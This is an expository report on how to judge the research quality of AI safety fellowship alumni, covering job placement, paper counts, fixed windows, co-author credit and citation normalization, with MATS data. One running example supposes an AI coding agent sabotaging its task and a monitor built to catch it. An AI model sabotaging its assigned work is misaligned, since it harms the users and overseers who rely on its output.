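# Measuring the research quality of AI safety training program alumni

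## What research quality means and why a job count does not show it

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of its new researchers enter through fixed-term training programs, often called fellowships, in which newcomers do AI safety research under a mentor. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programs in 2026 and puts the acceptance rate at many of them below 3%. The programs mostly report how many of their alumni found work in the field. That count does not show whether those alumni do good research, which is harder to measure.

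### What the programs are

MATS, a large fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, is a typical case. MATS reports that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. Each fellow works on a research project with guidance from a mentor, and a research manager helps scope the project and clear obstacles. The main program has usually lasted 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and over 80% of them are accepted. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS shortened the main program to 10 weeks and offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for compute (computer time for experiments), and housing, meals and travel. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. They volunteer their time and choose their own fellows.

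Some AI companies run their own programs. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week for four months, has its own staff mentor them, and aims for a public output such as a paper. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, with a paper, benchmark or dataset due at the end. Policy research has similar programs, such as GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, which pays £12,000 for three months in London.

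Philanthropy pays for much of the rest. The most prominent funder is Coefficient Giving, which supports MATS and has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos (2026). Kairos runs SPAR, a research program that expected to take well over 500 people in its latest round. Funders giving this much want a numerical measure of results, and the usual one is job placement.

### What a placement shows

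A placement is an alumnus getting a job or funded position in the field. MATS reports on its website that 75% of alumni have been placed, while Ryan Kidd, who wrote a MATS fundraising appeal, gave 80% for those who took part before 2025. Kairos counted about 80 placements across its programs. It used an AI agent to search for former participants in full-time AI safety roles, then staff checked each one by hand and kept those whose employer they considered "mission-aligned". Even this simple count therefore depends on a judgment about which employers belong to the field.

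A job count shows how many alumni someone was willing to hire. Suppose two alumni, Ana and Ben, finish the same program in the same month and take the same role at the same nonprofit. Ana's project reported that a cheap monitor catches 95% of the cases in which an AI coding agent sabotages its task, but she had tuned the monitor on the same examples she used to test it. On new examples, it catches about half. Ben's project found a flaw in a test that several companies rely on before releasing a model, showed that the flaw turns up in six different models, and included code that lets anyone check the result. Ana and Ben each add one to the placement count, while a third fellow who did better work than either and then returned to a physics doctorate adds nothing.

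Placement probably reflects research quality to some extent, because employers look at research before they hire. But when John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, he found that they put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's endorsement, than on publications. He also found that a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors holds hiring back, as do headcount limits at some larger organizations. A placement rate can therefore fall because of a hiring freeze even if the alumni's research is as good as before. Hiring judgments are also uncertain. According to Żurek, even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance.

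Anthropic's figure is a partial exception. Over 40% of fellows in its earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, and Anthropic had watched them work for months. Those offers are better evidence than offers based on interviews, though still evidence of fitness for a job at Anthropic.

Placement is also a weak measure because nearly everyone scores the same. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and tabulated 106 responses by cohort. In every cohort, between 83% and 100% of respondents worked at an AI safety organization, while the share who had published anything since the program ranged from 33% to 100%. The samples are small (one cohort has four people), engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and the written summary beside the table gives affiliation as "50–80%+", which does not match the table. Still, if the table is even roughly right, placement is of little use for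 distinguishing between alumni.

### Output, quality, ability and effect

Programs' public pages tend to mix several kinds of figures. MATS groups more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each) with the 75% of alumni in the field. Kidd's appeal adds a participant rating of 9.4 out of 10. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, reports 8.8 out of 10 for program quality but also warns, unusually, that satisfaction scores are easy to game and "not the same as research impact". None of these numbers measures research quality, which has to be distinguished from output, ability and effect.

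Output is how much the alumni produced, such as papers, datasets and software. The term is established in charity evaluation, where GiveWell distinguishes outputs, such as treating a child with a full course of malaria medicine, from outcomes, such as a life saved. Counting courses of medicine makes sense because they are nearly standard, but research papers vary enormously in quality, so a count of 220 papers doesn't show how good they are.

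Research quality is how sound, original and useful a piece of research is. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), academics who try to define it usually settle on rigour, originality and significance, and tend to leave citations out. *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (2024) draws much the same set from earlier studies: plausibility or reliability, originality, and value. The British star scale, reproduced in *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025), runs from one star for work "recognised nationally" to four for work that is "world-leading", and each grade covers originality, significance and rigour together. Work can be strong on one of these and weak on another, so a rigorous replication of a known result and an original idea tested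 with a shaky experiment could both get two stars.

Judging a person's research ability means predicting what they would do next. A fellow's paper is poor evidence of this on its own, because the mentor may have picked the question, the research manager may have narrowed it, and co-authors may have written the code. Teichman's interviewees complained that three-month projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision.

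Effect is what a piece of work changed in the world. *Revisiting the scientometric conceptualization of impact and its measurement* (2018) describes research as a chain from funding through projects to results, which produce outcomes only once somebody uses them. It also argues that quality and impact are the same thing, because the point of a publication is to influence later science. That is easier to accept for thirty-year-old work than for work by last summer's cohort. Ana's monitor could be in five products by spring, while Ben's result could sit unread because nobody has heard of him. Quality and effect do overlap, since "useful" is part of the definition of quality, but a reader who grades usefulness is estimating the work's likely value, and effect is the value it turned out to have.

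Which of these matters depends on who is asking. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant ultimately cares about the effect the program added. That effect can take years to appear, so when the renewal is due, the best available evidence of it is the quality of the cohort's work. Funders may turn to job counts instead. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a grant round that also covered careers in global health, animal welfare and climate. Coefficient Giving judged one large group of career programs in that round by how many high-impact career transitions they could bring about per unit of budget. By that measure, a program whose alumni were all like Ana would score the same as one whose alumni were all like Ben. Coefficient Giving also found that applicants monitor their outcomes in widely different ways, and it is considering a project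 to set clearer standards.

A program choosing mentors needs to know the quality of the work from each mentor's group across several fellows, with some allowance for famous mentors getting the strongest applicants. Choosing by number of papers would favor mentors who split one finding into three papers. An employer needs to judge a candidate's ability, using the candidate's past work and any account the mentor can give of who did what. The program's placement rate only shows what other employers decided about other people.

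### Validity, reliability, rank correlation and lag

A signal is anything observable used to infer research quality, such as a paper, a citation or a rating. Four terms help in judging a signal.

Validity is the degree to which a signal tracks what it is meant to track. Suppose careful readers judge the work of ten alumni and find five strong and five weak. If four alumni in each group have jobs in the field, then having a job has no validity as a signal of quality among these ten. If four of the strong alumni but only one of the weak had jobs, it would have considerable validity.

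Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one reviewer scores five papers 8, 6, 7, 4 and 5, and a second scores the same papers 7, 6, 8, 5 and 4, the correlation between their scores is 0.8, which is an estimate of a single reviewer's reliability. A reliable measure is not necessarily valid. Two clerks who count jobs from the same list will agree almost perfectly, even though their count may be unrelated to the quality of the research. Low reliability does limit validity, however. If the errors are random, a score with a reliability of 0.36 cannot correlate with true quality at more than 0.6, the square root of 0.36.

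Rank correlation, written ρ, is how closely two orderings of the same people agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The usual formula takes the difference d between each person's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a panel ranks five alumni 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a count of their papers ranks them 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 8, and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The paper count gets the order broadly right but misplaces everyone by at least one position. Job placement often gives no order to compare, because most of the group is tied.

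Lag is the time between the work and the signal. A fellow who finishes in June might submit a paper in September, hear of its acceptance in January and see the first citation from a stranger the following June. The lag is 7 months for the acceptance and 12 for the citation, so a funder who decides in December sees neither. In MATS's survey, 40% and 33% of respondents in the two most recent cohort groups had published anything since the program, while all respondents in two groups from several cohorts earlier had, which is consistent with such a lag. Some of that gap could be a real difference between the groups, which number between 4 and 18 people, but much of it is probably because the earlier groups have had more time to publish.

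### What programs publish about their results

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters audited what 17 AI safety training programs disclose. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programs. They included MATS, SPAR, Pathfinder (Kairos's support program for university groups), the Anthropic Fellows and the course provider BlueDot Impact. She used AI to search for and extract each program's claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

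Only two of the 17 programs published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. Two published caveats about their methods alongside the headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had settled on its outcome measures before a cohort ran, and none had compared its alumni with rejected applicants or any other group.

When a program doesn't disclose its survey's response rate, readers can't work out how far a result could be from the true figure for all alumni. MATS, one of the two programs that disclosed a rate, had 46% of alumni respond. Suppose 80% of respondents to a survey with that response rate say they work in the field. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the nonrespondents do, to 91%, if all of them do. A program that tracks jobs, papers, new organizations and satisfaction can also lead with whichever result looks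 best, unless it fixes its measures in advance. Thomas-Walters found that BlueDot claimed a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or indicating how many graduates the share was based on.

Her audit covers public pages, and programs or funders may know more than they publish. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and never released them. That may well be true, but outsiders can't use unreleased investigations to judge a claim. ML4Good, a training program that was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, with a response rate and caveats.

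Thomas-Walters then proposed a study that programs could run cheaply on their past applicants. Its main outcome would be full-time work in AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publication as the secondary outcome. She chose these outcomes because an outsider can look them up without relying on survey responses. They are reasonable for her question, which is whether a program changes careers, but neither measures research quality. Ana and Ben would both count as successes on the first, and on the second too if Ana's reviewers missed what she did with her test examples. AI Safety Camp was the only program in the audit that had paid for an outside assessment and published it in full, but the assessor, Arb Research, declined to grade the quality of the research. Kidd, in his exchange with Thomas-Walters's readers, suggested measuring quality by having a panel of experts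 assess what each fellow had produced by the end of the program.

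## Listing what alumni produced and counting papers

Before a panel can grade what fellows produced, someone has to find and list it. Counting the papers on that list gives the simplest signal of research quality. The count takes little work and an outsider can repeat it, but the total depends on choices that programs seldom state, such as which alumni are included and how long after the program their papers are counted.

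### Listing everyone, including people who don't reply

The list of alumni should come from enrollment records, so that it includes fellows who left the field or stopped answering email. Programs often survey alumni about their publications instead, but alumni who have published are more likely to reply.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023), and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 68% had published alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, during or since the program. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 31% to 85%, depending on how many of those who didn't reply had published. When asked what difference the program had made, 78% answered that they might not, or probably would not, have published the work if they hadn't attended MATS, and 8% thought its quality was "much higher"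 as a result. Respondents were guessing what would have happened otherwise, and most of them liked the program.

The 2025 survey received 123 replies, but MATS tabulated only the 106 from cohort 4.0 onward. Of those, about 68 (64%) had published something since the program, and about 35 (33%) had a paper at a top-tier conference. Engaged alumni were overrepresented among the replies, which raises these figures, but MATS also counted blank answers as "no", which lowers them.

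Other MATS data give a rough idea of the size of that tilt. MATS's tracker of alumni publications also lists people with none, and *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned MATS analysis from May 2026, tabulates it by cohort. In the 2025 survey, all ten respondents from cohort 5 and its extension had published, compared with 33 of the 51 people in the tracker. If the ten were a random draw from those 51, the chance that all of them had published would be under 1%. Extra time cannot explain the gap, because the tracker figures are later and should be higher. Part of the gap may come from respondents counting forum posts that the tracker leaves out. The rest probably comes from people without papers not replying.

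### Searching by name

The next step is to search preprint servers, conference sites, research forums and code repositories for each person's work. The mix of AI search and manual checking that Kairos used to find jobs also suits this step. Manual checking matters because a search by name can return papers by other people with the same name and miss work published under a former name or a pseudonym. Some papers are also falsely attributed. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points to documented cases of AI-generated articles credited to real people who didn't write them.

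A name match should therefore count only if another detail supports it, such as the mentor's name in the author list. The program can then send each alumnus their list to correct. If the search finds nothing and the alumnus doesn't answer, the program should record "nothing found" rather than a confirmed zero.

Totals need checking as well. MATS's May 2026 analysis has 12 published alumni from cohort 9.0 in one table and 13 in another. Its main table covers 382 people, but the tracker has 584 entries, and the analysis doesn't explain the difference of 202. Duplicate entries would account for most of it if the 179 people listed under an extension each have another entry for the main program.

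### Deciding what counts

Most machine learning research first appears as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, usually on a server called arXiv. The same work may then go to a workshop, a small meeting with light reviewing that runs alongside a conference, and later to the conference itself. AI safety researchers also post findings on forums such as LessWrong. Policy researchers write reports, others release code or datasets, and some important work never becomes public.

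LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication in MATS's 2024 survey, at 45%. A count limited to conference papers omits these posts, but if the count includes every publication, a two-page post counts as much as a year of experiments.

Counting different kinds of output together also makes mistakes more likely. In a retrospective on its 5.1 extension, MATS reported that 75% of the 36 fellows had published their results as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. According to the summary, 57% of those who published got into a conference, or about 15 fellows, but according to the main text, 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, or about 21. Both figures seem to be based on the 18 fellows whom MATS reached about five months after the extension.

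Giving each kind of output its own column is safer, as is counting a piece of research only once, however many forms it takes. Ben's discovery of a flaw in a safety test, for example, could appear as a forum post in July, a preprint in September, a workshop paper in December and a conference paper the next spring. If each version were counted separately, he would be credited with four outputs for one finding.

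Separate columns also keep a comparison from favoring one field. MATS has tracks in policy, technical governance and theory as well as empirical research, and a fellow who spends the summer writing a report for regulators isn't trying to publish at a machine learning conference.

### Dividing credit among co-authors

*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), which covers 17 million papers published since 2000, is one of many studies to find that papers now have more authors. It also notes that common measures such as the h-index do not adjust for the number of authors. This problem is worse for training programs, because fellows write with each other and with their mentors.

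Suppose Ben writes his paper with two other fellows, their mentor and an engineer. If every author gets full credit, the one paper counts as three for the alumni. Fractional counting gives each of the five authors a fifth, so the three fellows get a total of 0.6. This accounts somewhat for the mentor's contribution, but Ben, who found the flaw, gets no more credit than a colleague who tidied the figures. Counting only first authors gives Ben full credit. This works when the first author did most of the work, as is usually the case in machine learning, but not in theoretical computer science, where authors are normally listed alphabetically.

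Counting authorships instead of distinct papers can change a total a great deal. In MATS's tracker, the 33 people listed under the 6.1 extension have a median of three papers each, and 31 of them have at least one, so together they have at least 65 authorships. If each paper had three of these people as authors, 22 papers would be enough to account for those 65 authorships.

For a program as a whole, it makes sense to count distinct works. For one person, a description of what they did is more useful than a number. CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles, separates designing a study from writing its software, for example, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle who is responsible. A sentence or two from the alumnus, confirmed by the mentor, would often be enough.

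### Separating the program's project from later work

A fellow's project paper depends heavily on supervision, so work the same person does two years later with a different team is better evidence of ability. Publication counts often combine the two. MATS's 2024 figure covers work "during or since" the program. The outcome in the May 2026 analysis is labeled "post-program", but anyone with at least one tracked publication qualifies, so papers from the program's project appear to count.

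Extensions make it harder to tell which papers came from the program. Almost all the fellows in the 5.1 extension told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum in the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. They used the extension to finish their experiments and write them up. A paper that appears a year after the main program may therefore still report a project that began there.

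Arb Research used a stricter count in its assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small project teams. Two of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, though the investigator worked independently of them. Only 24 people answered Arb's survey, so for its main estimate Arb looked up the publication history of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and 48 had what Arb counted as a publication. Arb then excluded the camp projects and any follow-on work, and found 21 people who had published nothing before the camp and something after it. On closer inspection, it removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8.

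The success rate of the same 101 people ranges from 8% to 66%, depending on the definition. Arb wanted to know how many careers the camp had redirected, so the strictest definition makes sense for that purpose. It would be a bad definition for judging research, because it excludes everyone who arrived with experience.

Arb did not grade this work because the alignment problem may have no solution, and because it is often unclear how much a piece of work contributes to safety and how much to making AI more capable. It instead used simpler measures, such as the number of publications, which it acknowledged were flawed. Arb had good reasons not to estimate a paper's eventual effect, but weaker reasons not to check whether the paper was sound. A reviewer doesn't need a solution to alignment to notice that Ana tested her monitor on the same examples she had used to tune it.

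Work from before the program belongs on the list too, because a high paper count may partly reflect that a program admits people who already publish. In the May 2026 analysis, MATS tried to predict from application data which fellows would publish. Its models scored a fellow who later published above one who didn't 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the strongest predictor was a score for the applicant's earlier publication record. MATS tested each model on the same small group it had used to fit it, so the true accuracy is probably lower.

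### Fixing the window

A fixed window is the same length of time after the program for every cohort compared. Without one, newer cohorts can look worse because they have had less time to publish. In MATS's tracker, 31 of the 33 people listed under 6.1 (94%) had at least one tracked paper by May 2026, compared with 12 of the 87 people in cohort 9.0 (14%). MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the same rates and attributes most of the decline to time. People in 6.0 had had about two years to publish, and people in 9.0 about six months.

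MATS adds to the contrast by listing everyone under the latest cohort they attended, so a fellow who stays for an extension moves from the 8.0 row to the 8.1 row. The extension rows therefore contain people who had months of extra research time and had passed another round of selection. For 5.1, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, based partly on their mentors' endorsements and the quality of their research plans. The main rows contain only the people who remain, which in cohort 8 was 21 out of 96. Cohort 9.0 has no extension row yet, so it hasn't lost anyone this way. Adding each extension back to its main cohort removes this distortion.

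| Cohort | Listed under main program | Listed under extension | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | no row yet | 12 of 87 (14%) |

*MATS alumni with at least one tracked paper, May 2026.*

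Merging narrows the range for cohorts 5 to 8 to 59–77%, but it still doesn't give a fair ranking. Cohort 8 has had less time than cohort 6, and its rate would probably rise if someone repeated the count in a year. Cohort 5 has had the most time but trails cohorts 6 and 7. That could reflect a real difference in the fellows or their projects, but with groups this small, an 11-point gap could also be chance.

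A fair comparison needs the date of each person's first paper, which MATS's table doesn't include. Cohort 6's current figure of 76% doesn't show how many of its 75 people had published within six months of the program. If 11 had, its rate at that point would have been 15%, about the same as cohort 9's 14%. If 30 had, its rate would have been 40%, far above cohort 9's.

The period for counting papers should start at the same event for everyone, and the end of the main program is the simplest choice. If it started at the end of the extension for those who stayed, they would get up to a year of extra working time before it began.

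A six-month window gives an early answer but catches few papers. After about two years, nearly everyone in the 6.1 group has published, so a yes-or-no measure hardly distinguishes between them, a weakness it shares with job placement. A program could report the share of alumni who have published at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, so that a funder could compare a new cohort with older ones at the same age.

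The average citation counts that MATS lists beside these rates need the same care. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with the help of large language models had fewer total citations than other papers, but not consistently fewer over the same length of time after publication.

### How AI writing weakens the count

Counting papers over equal windows corrects for how much time alumni have had, but not for the fact that papers now take less work to produce. An alumnus writing in late 2026 has AI tools that the fellows of cohort 5 lacked in 2024, so two papers in a year no longer represent the same amount of work as they did then.

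*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, with AI tools driving part of the increase. On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit applies only to the person who submits, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, so co-authors can take turns. Submissions rose again in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

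Conferences have the same trouble. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's 2027 program committee expects 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. It fears that people who write such papers couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

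STOC therefore limited each author to five submissions and made the papers and their authors' names public. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows AI use but requires authors to disclose substantive use. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must be visible and give the talk in person, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Even with these requirements, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number.

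Some of the extra papers may be very good, but it is harder to infer an author's ability from them. A correct paper on a hard problem used to be fair evidence that its authors could do such work again. If they don't understand the paper, it can still be valuable to the field, but it is poor evidence of their ability.

Limits on submissions can instead lower a count. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) warns that the five-paper limit might hurt students with an active advisor. A mentor with six fellows who each had a paper ready would have to take their own name off one paper or leave it out of that year's conference, which would lower the program's count for a reason unrelated to the research.

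Some papers that would be included in a count contain no findings. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) searched arXiv and the submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine learning conference, for manuscripts that describe their own results as placeholders or leave them blank. He listed 20 ICLR submissions and more than ten arXiv papers. One arXiv paper reports success rates of up to 100% in its abstract, but its table captions describe the numbers as a planning scenario and "not measured results". Shah notes that such statements don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead. His examples are very few compared with the 60,000 submissions that STOC's committee reports for ICLR 2027, but his search could find only manuscripts that still contained the placeholder text or blanks.

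Judging papers by their writing doesn't help much either. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of peer-reviewed publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The study suggests that editors and reviewers may therefore rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. For a new researcher, that pedigree could be the name of the training program, in which case an acceptance would partly reflect the program's reputation, the very thing it is supposed to test.

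Researchers who publish often also seem to use AI more. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that computer science papers tended to contain more AI-modified text when their first author had posted three or more preprints that year. A ranking by number of papers may therefore partly reflect how heavily people use AI. Heavier use doesn't necessarily mean worse research, since a researcher may use AI only to polish sentences.

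A training program could use STOC's remedy and ask each alumnus to explain one piece of work in a half-hour talk with questions. One listener would need about 44 hours to hear all 87 people in a cohort the size of 9.0. Asking Ana where her test examples came from would expose the problem with her work.

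## Reading citations of alumni papers

A paper count gives careless work the same weight as careful work. A paper's citation count, the number of later works that list it as a reference, depends on which papers other researchers choose to cite. It therefore tracks quality only to the extent that they cite work because it is good.

*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) lists several other reasons for citing. Authors cite papers as background, to refute them, or to show that a new method does better. They also tend to cite well-known scholars, friends and editors. Ana's monitor could collect citations for most of these reasons. Before anyone reran it on new examples, a dozen later papers might list it as one of several existing monitors, and a few more might treat its 95% as the figure to beat. Citation databases also leave out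 much work that never appears in a journal, so a fellow who wrote a report for regulators may have no citation count.

### Correcting for field and year

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite far more than others. The usual correction divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year:

normalized score = citations of the paper / average citations of papers from the same field and year

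A score of 1 is average. A percentile instead gives the paper's position in that group:

percentile = 100 × papers in the group with fewer citations / all papers in the group

Suppose Ben's paper is two years old and has 15 citations. A real comparison group has hundreds or thousands of papers, but this example uses ten to keep the arithmetic short. They have 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15, 30 and 130 citations. The average is 20, so Ben's normalized score is 15/20 = 0.75, which looks poor. Yet seven of the ten papers have fewer citations than his, which puts his paper at the 70th percentile. The two results conflict because of the paper with 130 citations. Without it, the average would be 7.8 and Ben's score would be 1.9.

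Thelwall and colleagues reduce the effect of such outliers by replacing each citation count c with ln(1 + c) and then dividing by the average of those values. In Ben's group the average is 2.01 and his value is ln(16) = 2.77, so his score is 1.38. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, instead calculate the share of an institution's papers that are among the 10% most cited in their field and year. That works well for a university with hundreds of papers, but Ben's paper would only be classed as outside the top 10%, as would a paper with no citations.

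All these corrections depend on which papers go into the comparison group. Thelwall and colleagues used the 326 narrow fields of Scopus, a large citation database, while Traag and Waltman used about 4,000 fields that an algorithm built from citation links. Ben's paper on a flawed safety test could be grouped with papers on language models or on software testing. If the language model papers averaged 20 citations and the software testing papers averaged 6, his score would be 0.75 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. A program should choose the field before it looks at the scores.

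A paper from January has had 11 months longer to collect citations than one from December of the same year, which is a large advantage when both are about two years old. Grouping young papers by quarter rather than by year would reduce this advantage.

### Lag and skew in the MATS data

The tracker behind MATS's May 2026 analysis also records citations. MATS did not adjust them for age or field.

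| Cohort | Mean citations, main program | Mean citations, extension | Merged mean | Median papers, main / extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.7 | 45.9 | 43.8 | 1 / 1 |
| 6 | 33.0 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 1 / 3 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 2 / 2 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 0 / 1 |
| 9 | 2.2 | no row yet | 2.2 | 0 / no row yet |

*Citations and papers per MATS alumnus, May 2026.*

Mean citations fall from 41.7 in cohort 5.0 to 2.2 in cohort 9.0, mostly because newer papers have had less time to be cited. People listed under 7.0 have a median of two papers, against one for 5.0, and a larger share of them have published, yet they have only a quarter as many citations. A funder who compared these averages directly would wrongly conclude that MATS had become much worse.

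The means also don't show how unevenly citations are spread. In cohort 9.0, only 12 of the 87 people had a tracked paper, so at least 75 had no citations and the median is zero. A mean of 2.2 across 87 people comes to about 190 citations, or 16 for each of the 12. The tracker counts a paper's citations once for each person, so a single paper with 50 citations and two authors from the cohort would account for more than half of the total.

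The average citation count of a journal or conference is an unreliable substitute for the citations of a paper too new to have any. The best-known such average is the Impact Factor. A journal's 2024 Impact Factor is the average number of citations that its articles from 2022 and 2023 received in 2024. The University of Helsinki's *Number of citations and impact of publications* warns against using it to estimate an individual article's citations, because citation counts are skewed and a few heavily cited articles can raise a journal's average far above what most of its articles get.

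### Program totals and famous mentors

A program's totals grow with its size and age. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. Its website now lists 631 fellows, 220 papers, 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59. Papers increased by about half, while citations grew to 2.6 times as many, raising citations per paper from about 49 to about 86. Newer papers may have been unusually popular, or MATS may have changed how it counts. But older papers would have gained citations in any case, and MATS's citation total would keep rising for years even if the program closed.

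The tracker gives a rough idea of where the 19,000 citations come from. In May 2026, people listed under cohorts 5 to 9 had about 6,800 citations in total, even with co-authored papers counted once for each alumnus. The website's total is more recent and may cover more papers, but the gap suggests that many of the 19,000 citations are to papers by fellows from before cohort 5, whose papers are the oldest.

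A program's h-index grows with its number of papers, even if the papers get no better. A program whose ten papers have 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation has an h-index of 5. If it merged with another program with the same citation counts, the combined h-index would be 7.

The h-index is also a poor measure of how citations are distributed. The h-index is 59 and there are about 220 papers, so the roughly 161 papers outside the top 59 have at most 59 citations each, or about 9,500 together. The top 59 therefore have at least half of the 19,000 citations. Given only the published figures, they could have nearly all of them, and a single paper could have more than 15,000. Listing the five most cited papers and the median for the rest would show how concentrated the citations are.

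A famous mentor also adds citations, because many researchers already follow the mentor's work and the mentor's own group will probably cite the paper in its next few projects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which MATS features on its website, has 19 authors, one of whom MATS lists as its fellow. The paper may be excellent, but its citation count can't show how many people would have read it without the other 18 names.

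A program can partly correct for this by leaving out citations from papers that share an author with the cited one. It can also compare a fellow's paper with papers that the same mentor wrote that year without fellows. If the mentor's papers average 40 citations and the fellow's has 35, those 35 are probably due more to the mentor than to the fellow.

### How citations compare with expert grades

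Even a perfectly corrected citation count covers only part of research quality. *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* (Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, 2019) reviewed several decades of studies and concluded that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations. It found no evidence that citations reflect soundness, originality or value to society. Citations are therefore mainly evidence of usefulness to other researchers.

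The largest tests compare citations with expert grades. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics grade university research on the four-star scale. *The Metric Tide*, an independent review published in 2015, examined whether metrics could replace those panels. According to Wired-Gov's *Metrics cannot replace peer review in the next REF*, the review compared 15 metrics, including citations and online attention, with the grades of 149,670 pieces of work from the 2014 REF. It found only weak correlations, which were significantly weaker for recent work.

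Thelwall and colleagues found that, for about 25,000 journal articles from 2008, grades correlated at 0.2 with raw citation counts and at 0.3 with counts adjusted for field. The correlation was 0.7 in clinical medicine and 0.6 in physics, chemistry and biology, but below 0.3 in most of the social sciences, arts and humanities. Articles from 2013, which were about a year old when the exercise began, showed weaker correlations than those from 2008. Alumni papers are usually closer in age to the 2013 group.

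Thelwall and colleagues noted that this analysis included an article more than once if authors at different universities had submitted it, gave no margins of error and relied on a single year of articles. They therefore ran a larger test on the 2021 exercise. The REF had to delete its individual grades for legal reasons, but the team received provisional grades before that. The team matched these grades to citations for 87,739 articles published between 2014 and 2018, and normalized the citations with the logarithmic method.

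The correlation was positive in all 34 subject areas but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and tended to be lower in engineering and the social sciences. In mathematics it was 0.35. If both citations (on a logarithmic scale) and quality followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that the more cited of two papers was better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At a correlation of 0.57, it would be better about 70% of the time.

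Very high citation counts did not guarantee quality either. Thelwall and colleagues took the 25 most cited articles in each subject and found no subject in which all 25 had four stars, though seven subjects came close. In most subjects, more than half of the 25 had fewer than four stars. Average grades rose roughly in line with the logarithm of citations, so going from 5 citations to 10 went with about the same rise in average grade as going from 50 to 100.

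Every article in the test had at least two years to collect citations, and restricting the test to articles with at least five years barely changed the correlations. In the earlier review, results were weak for articles about a year old. Together, these findings suggest that a program should wait two years before reading citations, but needn't wait five.

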